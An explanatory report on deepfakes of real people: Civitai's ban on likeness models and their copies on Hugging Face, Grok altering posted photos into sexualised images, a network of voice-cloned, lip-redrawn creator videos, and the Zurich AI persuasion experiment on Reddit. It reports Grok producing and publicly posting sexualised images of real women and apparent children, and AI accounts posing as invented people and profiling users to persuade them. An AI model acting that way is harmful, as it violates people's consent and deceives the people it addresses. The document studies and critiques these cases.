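*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article by 404 Media, reports that Civitai also blamed new laws, citing the European Union's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May. *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) explains that the US law prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the people shown, and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them on request.

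However, a model that can produce such an image is different from the image itself. Transformer pointed out two months later that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools. Civitai's ban therefore went well beyond what the Take It Down Act required, and pressure from payment companies was probably the more immediate cause. In July, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, also restricted models of celebrities and pornographic content under pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

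### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai let uploaders continue to access their files for a short period. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they copied models to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. The reporter had a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić, two Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026).

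The uploaders had given these models generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The archivists ran a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name, old address or SHA-256 hash.

Hugging Face could use the same hashes to refuse exact copies of models on the Zurich list, but an altered file or a newly trained model of the same person would get through. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a more general check that would examine a model's parameters and inner workings for signs of what it was fine-tuned on, without generating any images. The proposal still needs controlled experiments to show whether it works.

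Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's rules as prohibiting models of people who hadn't consented. 404 Media found that the rules banned sexual content made without consent but didn't explicitly forbid models of real people. Some models clearly broke the rules under either reading. Transformer sent the company links to models made for sexual images, including one of an actress with a teenage appearance. Hugging Face removed some of these models and left others, and it did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of them.

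Nobody seems to have published a new count of the re-uploaded models in 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) found very little moderation of Hugging Face's image tools, but it studied tools that alter a single photo without any training, so its results don't show how many LoRAs of real people remain. A member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee then asked the company, in a letter the committee published (2026), what review such tools went through before they became public. Some of the activity may also have become harder to observe. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes 4chan users learning to make sexual deepfakes privately as the penalties for sharing them increase.

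### What removal achieves after the downloads

A LoRA runs on the user's own computer and doesn't need a connection to the site it came from. When Civitai deleted its models, the copies people had already downloaded kept working, and the site could not recall them. The Oxford researchers had counted almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024.

Removal mainly affects people who don't have the file yet. Before the ban, someone could type a name into Civitai's search box, see sample pictures and download the model. Afterwards they had to know that an archive existed and how to use it, and many casual users probably wouldn't bother. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". The 5,000 models on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the number that Civitai deleted, but the reporter could count only the copies that the archive listed,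 and people may hold many more on their own disks.

Fast removal matters more for someone like Marta than for a film star. If a stranger uploads a model of her and the host deletes it the same day, few or no copies may exist. If the model stays up for a year, she can't know how many there are. She also has to find the model before she can complain about it, which is difficult if it is called "test model". Screening at upload would spare her the search, but the host has to be willing to do it.

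Even if Civitai deletes a model quickly, the uploader still has the original and the photos used to train it. If he loses the model, he can train another from the same 20 pictures.

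## Grok: altering a single posted photo

Making a LoRA of Marta takes a couple of dozen pictures and some training. At the end of 2025, X users could alter a single posted photo with no training, by replying to it and asking the chatbot Grok to change it. The altered picture then appeared publicly under the original post. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X. Within nine days, Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

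### How an editing model keeps a face

An image-editing model takes a photo and a written instruction and returns a changed photo. Developers can train one on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction, and the correctly edited picture. If the instruction is to replace a street with a forest, a person standing in the street has the same face in both pictures. The instruction doesn't describe the face, so a model that ignores the first picture will get it wrong and have a high loss. Over many examples, training adjusts the model's parameters until it preserves most of what the instruction doesn't mention.

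In a latent diffusion model like Stable Diffusion, this means adding one more input to the noise prediction:

ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y), r)

Here r is the reference photo in compressed form, and the other symbols are the same as before. When somebody edits Marta's beach photo, the parameters θ stay fixed and her photo is a new r. The model has learned to preserve faces in general, so it doesn't need training on hers.

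A common way to pass the details across is called attention. The software divides both pictures into small patches. For each patch of the new picture, it gives every patch i of the reference photo a relevance score s_i, and turns the scores into weights:

w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The model then mixes information from the reference patches in those proportions. Suppose it is working on Marta's left eye, and the reference photo has three patches: the same eye with a score of 4, her cheek with 1, and some sand with 0. The weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so nearly all the information comes from the eye in the photo. Real models repeat this for many patches and many layers. Some editing models build the picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, but they can use a reference photo in much the same way.

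The photo doesn't show what Marta's clothes cover, so a model asked for a picture of her with fewer clothes has to invent the body using what it learned from pictures of other people. The result can combine an accurate face with an invented body and may well look like a single genuine photograph.

### Why opting out of training does not help

An opt-out from training applies to the model's parameters, θ. It can keep Marta's photos out of the examples that a developer uses to adjust the next model, but an edit uses her photo as the input, r, after training has finished. A company that had never trained on a picture of her could still offer a tool that edits one.

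On X, training on a photo and altering it are easy to confuse because the same companies do both. *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (Patel, 2026) reports that lawyers suing xAI argue its terms make public X posts training data by default. If Marta changed that default, she would be refusing only the use of her picture for training. A stranger could still reply to her post and tag Grok's account to have the picture altered. The state of Oregon alleges in a complaint that users altered other people's images this way, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

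Making her account private, or deleting the photo before anyone asks for an edit, would protect her more. Grok needs the picture at the time of the request, so a stranger who can't see the post and hasn't saved a copy can't get the photo edited.

Several people say in lawsuits that Grok made altered images of them from a single posted photo. One woman says she posted a photo of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). KQED reports that another plaintiff posted a photo on 1 January and says Grok made at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man in the same case says he found two altered versions of a shirtless picture the day after he posted it.

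The photo doesn't have to be a public post. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* covers a separate case in which a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her.

### From the launch to the blocks

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it generated in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement on the site, without mentioning the images.

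X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (some reports give 9 January). Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. But the restriction applied regardless of what the picture showed, so subscribers could still generate the same kinds of images.

On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Afterwards Grok mostly did not fulfil requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Oregon's lawyers cite later tests in which Grok still generated sexualised images in some circumstances.

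Companies can filter the user's instruction for signs of what the user wants, and use a classifier to check the finished picture, however the request was worded. In November 2026 the company said it does both for every request. No filter catches everything. If a filter had stopped 99% of 3 million sexualised images, 30,000 would still have appeared.

### Two counts of the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, based the figure of 3 million on a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The group's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995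 such images, or 65% of the sample. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million.

The table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, but a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Software may have done the first sorting before people checked it.

The New York Times examined many more images but looked only for sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. At that rate, the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days would include at least 1.8 million such images.

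The two results are compatible because the Center's total includes men and children and covers two more days, and the newspaper chose a cautious estimate. An earlier count by the research group AI Forensics is also close. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found that 53% of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43% for women in minimal attire, although much of that sample predates the surge.

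The estimate for children rests on far fewer images. The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that seemed to show children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 on X (4.62 million divided by 20,000), which leads to the published estimate of 23,338. Another random sample would have contained a somewhat different number. The usual formula for the standard error of a share p in a sample of n is

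√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 101/20,000 = 0.00505 and n = 20,000, the standard error is 0.0005. A 95% range of 1.96 standard errors in each direction runs from 0.41% to 0.60% of all images, or about 18,800 to 27,900 images. The sample therefore supports a figure in the low tens of thousands, but not the "at least 23,000" given in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), because 23,000 is roughly the middle of the range.

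For the 3 million, the same formula gives a margin of about 31,000 either way. Classification mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for, could easily be larger than that, and they affect the children's figure too. If the analysis had overlooked a sexualised child in one of every thousand other sampled images, the children's estimate would rise by about 4,600. It would fall by a similar amount if 20 of the 101 were young-looking adults.

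Neither count could separate pictures made with consent from those made without it. The researchers saw finished pictures, which don't show whether the person in them asked for the edit, agreed to it, or even exists. Musk's bikini picture of himself would meet the Center's definition, and so would Marta's own beach photo if she were wearing a swimsuit and had only asked Grok to make the sky bluer. Many of the women clearly hadn't agreed, and some protested publicly under the posts, but nobody can work out from these data what share of the 3 million was made without consent.

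For the images of children, the uncertainty is whether each one shows a real child and meets the legal definition of abuse material, not whether anyone consented. A picture in swimwear may not meet that definition. The Center reported that 29% of the 101 images of children were still on X on 15 January.

### The cases against X

On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act to assess and deal with illegal content and to protect children (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that the act's scope kept xAI, the company that built the model, out of the investigation. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The case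 was still open then. Before Ofcom can make a final finding that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission accepts that platforms can choose which of their built-in services to assess, the duty will be much weaker.

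In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. By then SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had acquired xAI and renamed it. Oregon accuses the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and of lacking standard precautions, including adequate filtering and independent testing before release. The company replied that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and evaded its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. It also said it screens instructions and outputs. Both accounts could be partly true, since much of Oregon's complaint concerns January and the company was describing its current system.

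Oregon also points out that xAI and X sent the US clearing house 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation in January, up from 116,850 in December 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the totals aren't limited to Grok's output and a company that searches harder will also report more.

xAI has tried to move responsibility to its users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making abuse images with Grok, the first such case according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

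### Laws against intimate deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act, one of the laws Civitai cited for its ban, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply, so people depicted in January could not yet rely on the 48-hour limit. The act's ban on publishing such images covers nudity and sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. It is also less clear who "publishes" a picture when a user asks for it and the company's own account posts it. The ban doesn't cover pictures that someone makes in an app and never shares, because they aren't published.

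Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself, with a fine of $500,000 for each image. Musk sued the state's attorney general in July, arguing that the ban violates the constitutional right to free speech, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*.

The European Union has also banned nudification tools. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*), added a prohibition to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), it covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35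 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies may not sell systems made for this purpose, or other systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The second rule matters most for a general tool like Grok, whose maker can say it was never meant for undressing people. The regulation also prohibits "deployers" from using a system to create such content, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so national criminal law would normally apply to a classmate who makes one picture at home.

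A bikini covers what the regulation calls intimate parts, so the prohibition, read literally, may not apply to many of the pictures that the Center and The New York Times counted. The separate EU duty to mark AI output wouldn't help much either, because Grok posted the pictures from its own account and viewers already knew they were fake.

Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular sites for making fake nudes were still accessible in the EU on the day the prohibition took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading.

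### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI in a federal court in California. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse, which have circulated online for about 20 years, and that Grok then generated new images of her. Earlier plaintiffs had mostly complained that users gave Grok ordinary photos to alter. She wants compensation for herself and other victims, and a court order requiring xAI to stop generating such material and destroy what exists.

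Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used hashes to identify AI-generated images of her on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. That could be good evidence that the images show her, which is often hard to prove with AI-generated material. It wouldn't prove that xAI trained on the originals, because a user could have made images of her by supplying an old one as a reference input.

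The lawyers also rely on xAI's terms. If public posts and Grok's output are training data by default, they reason, abuse images posted on X probably entered the training data too. The terms make this possible, but they don't show which files xAI used or what it filtered out first. xAI's internal records might show this, if the court orders the company to produce them.

xAI did not respond to journalists' requests for comment on the lawsuit. Musk had written in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but that was a denial about its output. The company's statement in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued, described its safeguards and did not address the claim about training.

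## The Stolen Faces network: creators' videos given new voices and words

In the autumn of 2026, the operators of a network of fake TikTok and Instagram accounts took clips of real creators talking, replaced the voices with AI ones and redrew the lips to match. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, counts at least 293 accounts, 257 of them on TikTok. Between 7 August and 4 November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times.

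About 84% of the videos concerned Canada, and those on its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views. The period included elections in Quebec and British Columbia, a referendum in Alberta and the US midterms. The network's most-played story, a "48-hour ultimatum" from President Trump, was made up. It had 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total. One person can account for several plays, though, and the average video had only about 6,900. The accounts had roughly 30,500 TikTok followers registered in Canada or the United States.

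### Comparing a fake with its original

On 17 June 2026 Ashley Hetherington, an American creator, posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington seemed to talk about Canadian job losses, tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Raven had looped the first 21 seconds of her TikTok, forward and backward, for 200 seconds.

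The investigators played the two videos in step and compared the pixels in different parts of the picture. They measured the match with a correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If a_i is the brightness of pixel i in the original, b_i its brightness in the copy, and ā and b̄ the averages, the usual formula is

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(b_i − b̄)²)

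Suppose four pixels in the original have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the copy has 60, 70, 80 and 90, r is exactly 1, because brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the pattern. If the copy has 20, 10, 40 and 30, r is 300/500, or 0.6.

The median correlation was 0.90 for Hetherington's hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth. Compression probably explains why even the hair fell short of 1, but it affects the whole picture, so it can't easily explain the gap between the hair and the mouth. Timing might explain some of that gap, because mouths move more than hair, and even an unaltered copy would match worst at the mouth if it were a frame or two out of step. Running the same comparison on an unaltered repost would show how large that effect is. In this case, the soundtracks leave little doubt that the video was altered, because one is about dating and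 the other is about tariffs.

The method requires the original clip. Someone has to recognise the creator or search for the source, then line up the two videos in time and undo any cropping or resizing. The correlation also can't show which video came first, because swapping a and b gives the same r. The investigators relied on the posting dates for that, which were four months apart.

Comparing several fakes made from the same clip can expose them even without the original. Between 23 and 30 October, another Instagram account posted six reels of the creator Andrei Jikh, each with a different script. His head, eyes and shoulders moved the same way in all six, but his mouth moved differently. Nobody moves identically six times while saying six different things, so at least five of the reels had to be fakes. Raven's loop can be detected the same way, because the same 21 seconds of head movements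 recur with different words.

### Cloning a voice

A voice-cloning model needs the words to speak and a description of the voice. The description is often a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network, the speaker encoder, computes from a recording. Developers train the encoder on many people's speech so that recordings of the same person produce similar embeddings and those of different people produce different ones. The voice-cloning model learns how a voice with a given embedding sounds. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) explains that the model can then speak in a voice that was not in its training data if a user supplies the embedding of a single recording. The recording is a reference input, like Marta's photo.

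Some models use the recording more directly. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a method in which the model receives a clip and its transcript, then continues as though the same person were still talking. A raw clip also carries the speaker's rhythm and the sound of the room.

*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a phone and describes a voice with just 192 numbers. On everyday recordings, voice-comparison software scored its clones' similarity to the real speaker at 77.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.3 for two real recordings of the same person. The clones' score is somewhat inflated because the developers had used the same software to tune the model. Before that tuning, the model scored 74.0.

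Hetherington's original video lasted four minutes. One older system needs only 3 to 10 seconds of speech to clone a voice, according to *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning* (2025).

The network may not have needed to clone the creators' voices. Steel calls the new soundtracks "AI voices", which could mean clones or generic synthetic voices. A Canadian who had never heard Hetherington speak would have no reason to notice that the voice was not hers. Her regular followers might notice, and so might Marta's friends if someone used a generic voice to fake her speech.

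### Redrawing the lips

To fit a mouth to new speech, software hides the mouth area in each frame and has a model fill it in. The model receives the new audio, the rest of the frame, and a reference picture of the person. Training is awkward because the ideal examples, videos of the same person saying two different things with the same head movements in the same light, hardly exist.

Developers have mostly got around this by hiding the mouth in an ordinary video and training the model to restore it from the video's own soundtrack. With a different soundtrack, however, the original mouth becomes the wrong answer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VidDub*, therefore changed what counts as an error when the speech is new. In simplified form, their loss is

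L = average of (1 − M) × (error)² + λS

M is 1 inside the mouth area and 0 elsewhere, and the error is the difference between the model's prediction and the original video. S is a penalty for lips that don't match the sound, and λ sets its weight. M is 0 in Hetherington's hair, so any change there raises the loss. The first term is zero at her mouth, so the model can draw whatever makes S small.

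Another network calculates S. It turns the lips and the sound into two lists of numbers and takes the negative logarithm of their similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

Liu and colleagues tested the results with a standard score for how well lips match sound. Real videos scored 8.7 with their own soundtracks and 1.3 with somebody else's speech laid over them. After the slower version of VidDub redrew the lips, the score rose to 10.2. It probably scored higher than real speech because it was trained toward a similar measure, not because its lips are more convincing than real ones. Wav2Lip, a much smaller model from 2020, already reached 8.8, so the basic ability isn't new.

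Some older methods had to fit a model to one person, using video of that person. VidDub needs only the clip to be altered and the new speech, and *SyncEdit* (2026) describes a way to make the edit with an existing video model and no further training. According to *UniSync* (2026), older tools often blur the mouth, and newer ones can leave its colour slightly different from the surrounding skin. These flaws may be hard to see on a phone.

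### Can people hear the difference?

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports an online listening test in which 172 people aged 18 to 30 each heard 20 real voices and 20 clones, and could play each short clip only once. They classified 53.95% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They judged 56% of the real voices to be real, but also 49% of the clones. The same people did better with faces, classifying 65% correctly.

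Listeners' confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. By one measure, they tended to be slightly surer of their wrong answers about voices than of their right ones. Participants who said they had listened for breathing did a little better. The clips averaged less than three seconds, so longer speech might give listeners more to go on. But these listeners knew that some voices were fake, and people scrolling through TikTok aren't thinking about that.

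Listeners' accuracy at detecting fake voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts it between 60% and 80% in a large share of earlier experiments. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to the fakes but didn't improve their answers.

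A clone can also sound human without sounding like the right person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings of 100 public figures, averaging 11.6 seconds each, to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When both recordings were real and came from one person on different occasions, 69% of answers were "same". When one was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the figure was 59%, only 10 points lower. For pairs of different people, it was 26%.

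Clones did better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, where the median participant judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time. Pairs of real recordings also scored higher than in the other study, with a median of 100%, so the matching task was probably easier. In both studies, clones scored fairly close to real recordings but below them.

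### Why TikTok's label missed most of the fakes

TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of the network's videos built on real creators' footage. TikTok (2025) lists several ways a video can get a label. Uploaders can disclose that they used AI, but Steel found no disclosure on any of the network's videos. Content Credentials can reveal AI use if the tool added them, but TikTok acknowledges that such labels can disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again. The company also puts invisible watermarks on content made with its own AI tools, but these don't help it label videos made with other tools.

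That leaves TikTok's detection models, for which these videos are a hard case because most of each frame is genuine footage of a real person. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) shows how much this can affect detection. It measured the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that considered the whole face and whole sentences scored 0.51, while one that compared the lips with the sound frame by frame scored 0.99.

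A detector that does that well in a laboratory can still fail on a platform. *LADDER* (2026) warns that detectors trained on the output of one lip-redrawing tool often fail on others, and new tools appear quickly. Platforms also have to avoid labelling honest videos, including legitimate dubbing and clips whose sound has slipped out of sync.

C2PA, the organisation behind Content Credentials, reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, but that total doesn't measure how many fakes went unlabelled.

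Platforms might do better to look for copied video than for signs of AI. Because most of the picture is unchanged, a perceptual hash of the hair, eyes and background could match a fake to the creator's earlier post. Honest reposts and reaction videos would match too, so the platform would still have to check the mouth and the sound. It would also need a hash of the original. Hetherington's video was on TikTok and Raven's copy was on Instagram, so Meta would have had to get the hash from Hetherington or from TikTok, a competitor.

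### Who runs the network

The investigators connected the accounts through shared formats, titles, captions and typing mistakes. They concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America, because the accounts' registration and posting times did not fit its time zones. Activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, which Steel calls the only lead on which country the operators were in.

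These clues are decent evidence of the region the operators work from, but weak evidence that a government is behind them. Operators can schedule posts, buy accounts that somebody else registered, or work for a client in another country. The clues don't identify a person or an employer.

The motive is also unknown. The accounts had no visible way to make money, unlike a network of 340 Facebook pages that the same group had found in June earning money from AI-generated fake news. The accounts' political message was also inconsistent. In one reel Jikh announces that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that the country is building a future beyond the United States. The operators may have wanted to provoke arguments, test which scripts attracted viewers, or build an audience to use or sell later.

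The network grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 posting 108 a day. Every account was still active on 11 November, a week after data collection ended.

*Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier network of 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession using AI avatars and paid American actors, who frequently mispronounced words. Reusing an experienced creator's footage costs less than hiring an actor and probably looks more natural than an avatar.

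### What a creator could have done

Marta could make her account private, but Hetherington and Jikh need strangers to see their videos and would lose much of their audience if they did the same. Posting shorter clips wouldn't help much, because 21 seconds of footage can fill a video of more than three minutes. Opting out of AI training wouldn't help either, just as it wouldn't with Grok.

Creators can keep their original files and a record of when they posted them. This doesn't prevent a fake, but it makes a side-by-side comparison possible, and a signed original would be stronger evidence. Creators also have to find out that a fake exists. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports that Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers, learned about the fakes of him when followers sent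 him the videos. A creator with 300 followers may never find out that a fake exists.

Getting a fake removed can be slow. Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online* describes a creator named Paige who got thousands of followers to report a stolen clip. Within 48 hours the platform had rejected every report. It later removed the video briefly, then restored it. A formal intellectual-property claim finally worked. The form took 20 minutes and required government identification and video timestamps. In a separate case, an expert whose likeness appeared in fake health advertisements needed six weeks and several complaints, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025).

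Copyright claims suit this kind of fake fairly well because the video contains footage that the creator filmed and usually owns. She would have a weaker claim against a fake generated entirely from scratch. But if each of his six reels took Jikh 20 minutes, he would need two hours, and the same account could post another six the following week.

Platforms can act against many accounts at once. TikTok took action against 152 automated accounts that were reposting altered videos of Sydney Towle, a creator who had documented her terminal cancer. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, lists this among the results of its reporting, but most creators can't count on a journalist to investigate for them.

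Canadian law may eventually give them more help. The Strong and Free Elections Act became law in June 2026, and a parliamentary committee was still considering the Safe Social Media Act in mid-November. A Canadian court would have trouble reaching anonymous operators on another continent, so any help would probably have to come through duties on TikTok and Instagram.

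## The Reddit persuasion experiment: fake posts written from users' posts

The Stolen Faces accounts needed footage of real people, but written posts can be faked without anyone's face or voice. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost 4 million users. The accounts posed as invented people, so their comments were not deepfakes of anyone, but some of the comments drew on the posting histories of the users they were meant to persuade. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 in a post called *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

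### Three ways of writing a reply

On r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ). The researchers measured success as the share of AI comments that received one.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes three conditions, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic condition, language models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply then received these guesses along with the title and text. For the third condition, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on older comments that had won deltas in the forum.

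In each case the software drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply before an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

A model can guess users' traits from their past posts because people often reveal traits they don't state. Someone who never mentions her age or city may still write about her first job and a local sports team, and 100 posts can contain many such clues. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had consented, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*.

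The fine-tuned condition used a model trained on old comments, while the personalised condition used a poster's history as a reference input. If Marta used the forum, opting out of training would affect only the fine-tuning, as with her photos on X. Deleting her old posts would mainly limit the personalisation.

One comment usually reveals little about Marta, whereas one clear photo shows most of what a model needs to copy her face. But a long comment history can reveal things she never meant to publish, even if she uses a pseudonym, because the profiling model doesn't need her name.

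### The results

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers' analysis started with replies to 1,061 posts, but they discarded 583 posts that were no longer on the site, which left 478.

| Condition | What the model worked from | Comments that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
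| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about its author | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Fine-tuned | The post, after training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made almost no difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 159 posts, and the personalised replies won about 29 deltas against 27 for the generic ones. The standard error of a difference between two shares is

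√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With rates of 0.180 and 0.168 and 159 posts in each group, the standard error is 0.042. The 95% range for the difference of 1.2 percentage points therefore runs from about 7 points worse to 10 points better, so the experiment was too small to show whether reading people's histories helped. The guesses may also have been wrong, since the summary reports no test of their accuracy. EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* describes a controlled debate experiment in which people who argued with GPT-4 when it had access to their personal information were far more likely to change their opinion than people who argued with humans.

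The fine-tuned model's replies did worse than the generic ones, which is surprising for a model trained on successful arguments. But that condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The lower score could come from the fine-tuning or from the absence of the other two models.

### Problems with the human baseline

The gap between the AI comments and the human baseline is too large to be chance, but the comparison wasn't fair. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a quick sentence, while every AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their accounts with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised condition had a higher success rate than 98% of them. However, human users chose which posts to answer, and the AI accounts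 skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.

One counting rule favoured the humans. The researchers credited a human comment if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, even if a later reply had earned the delta.

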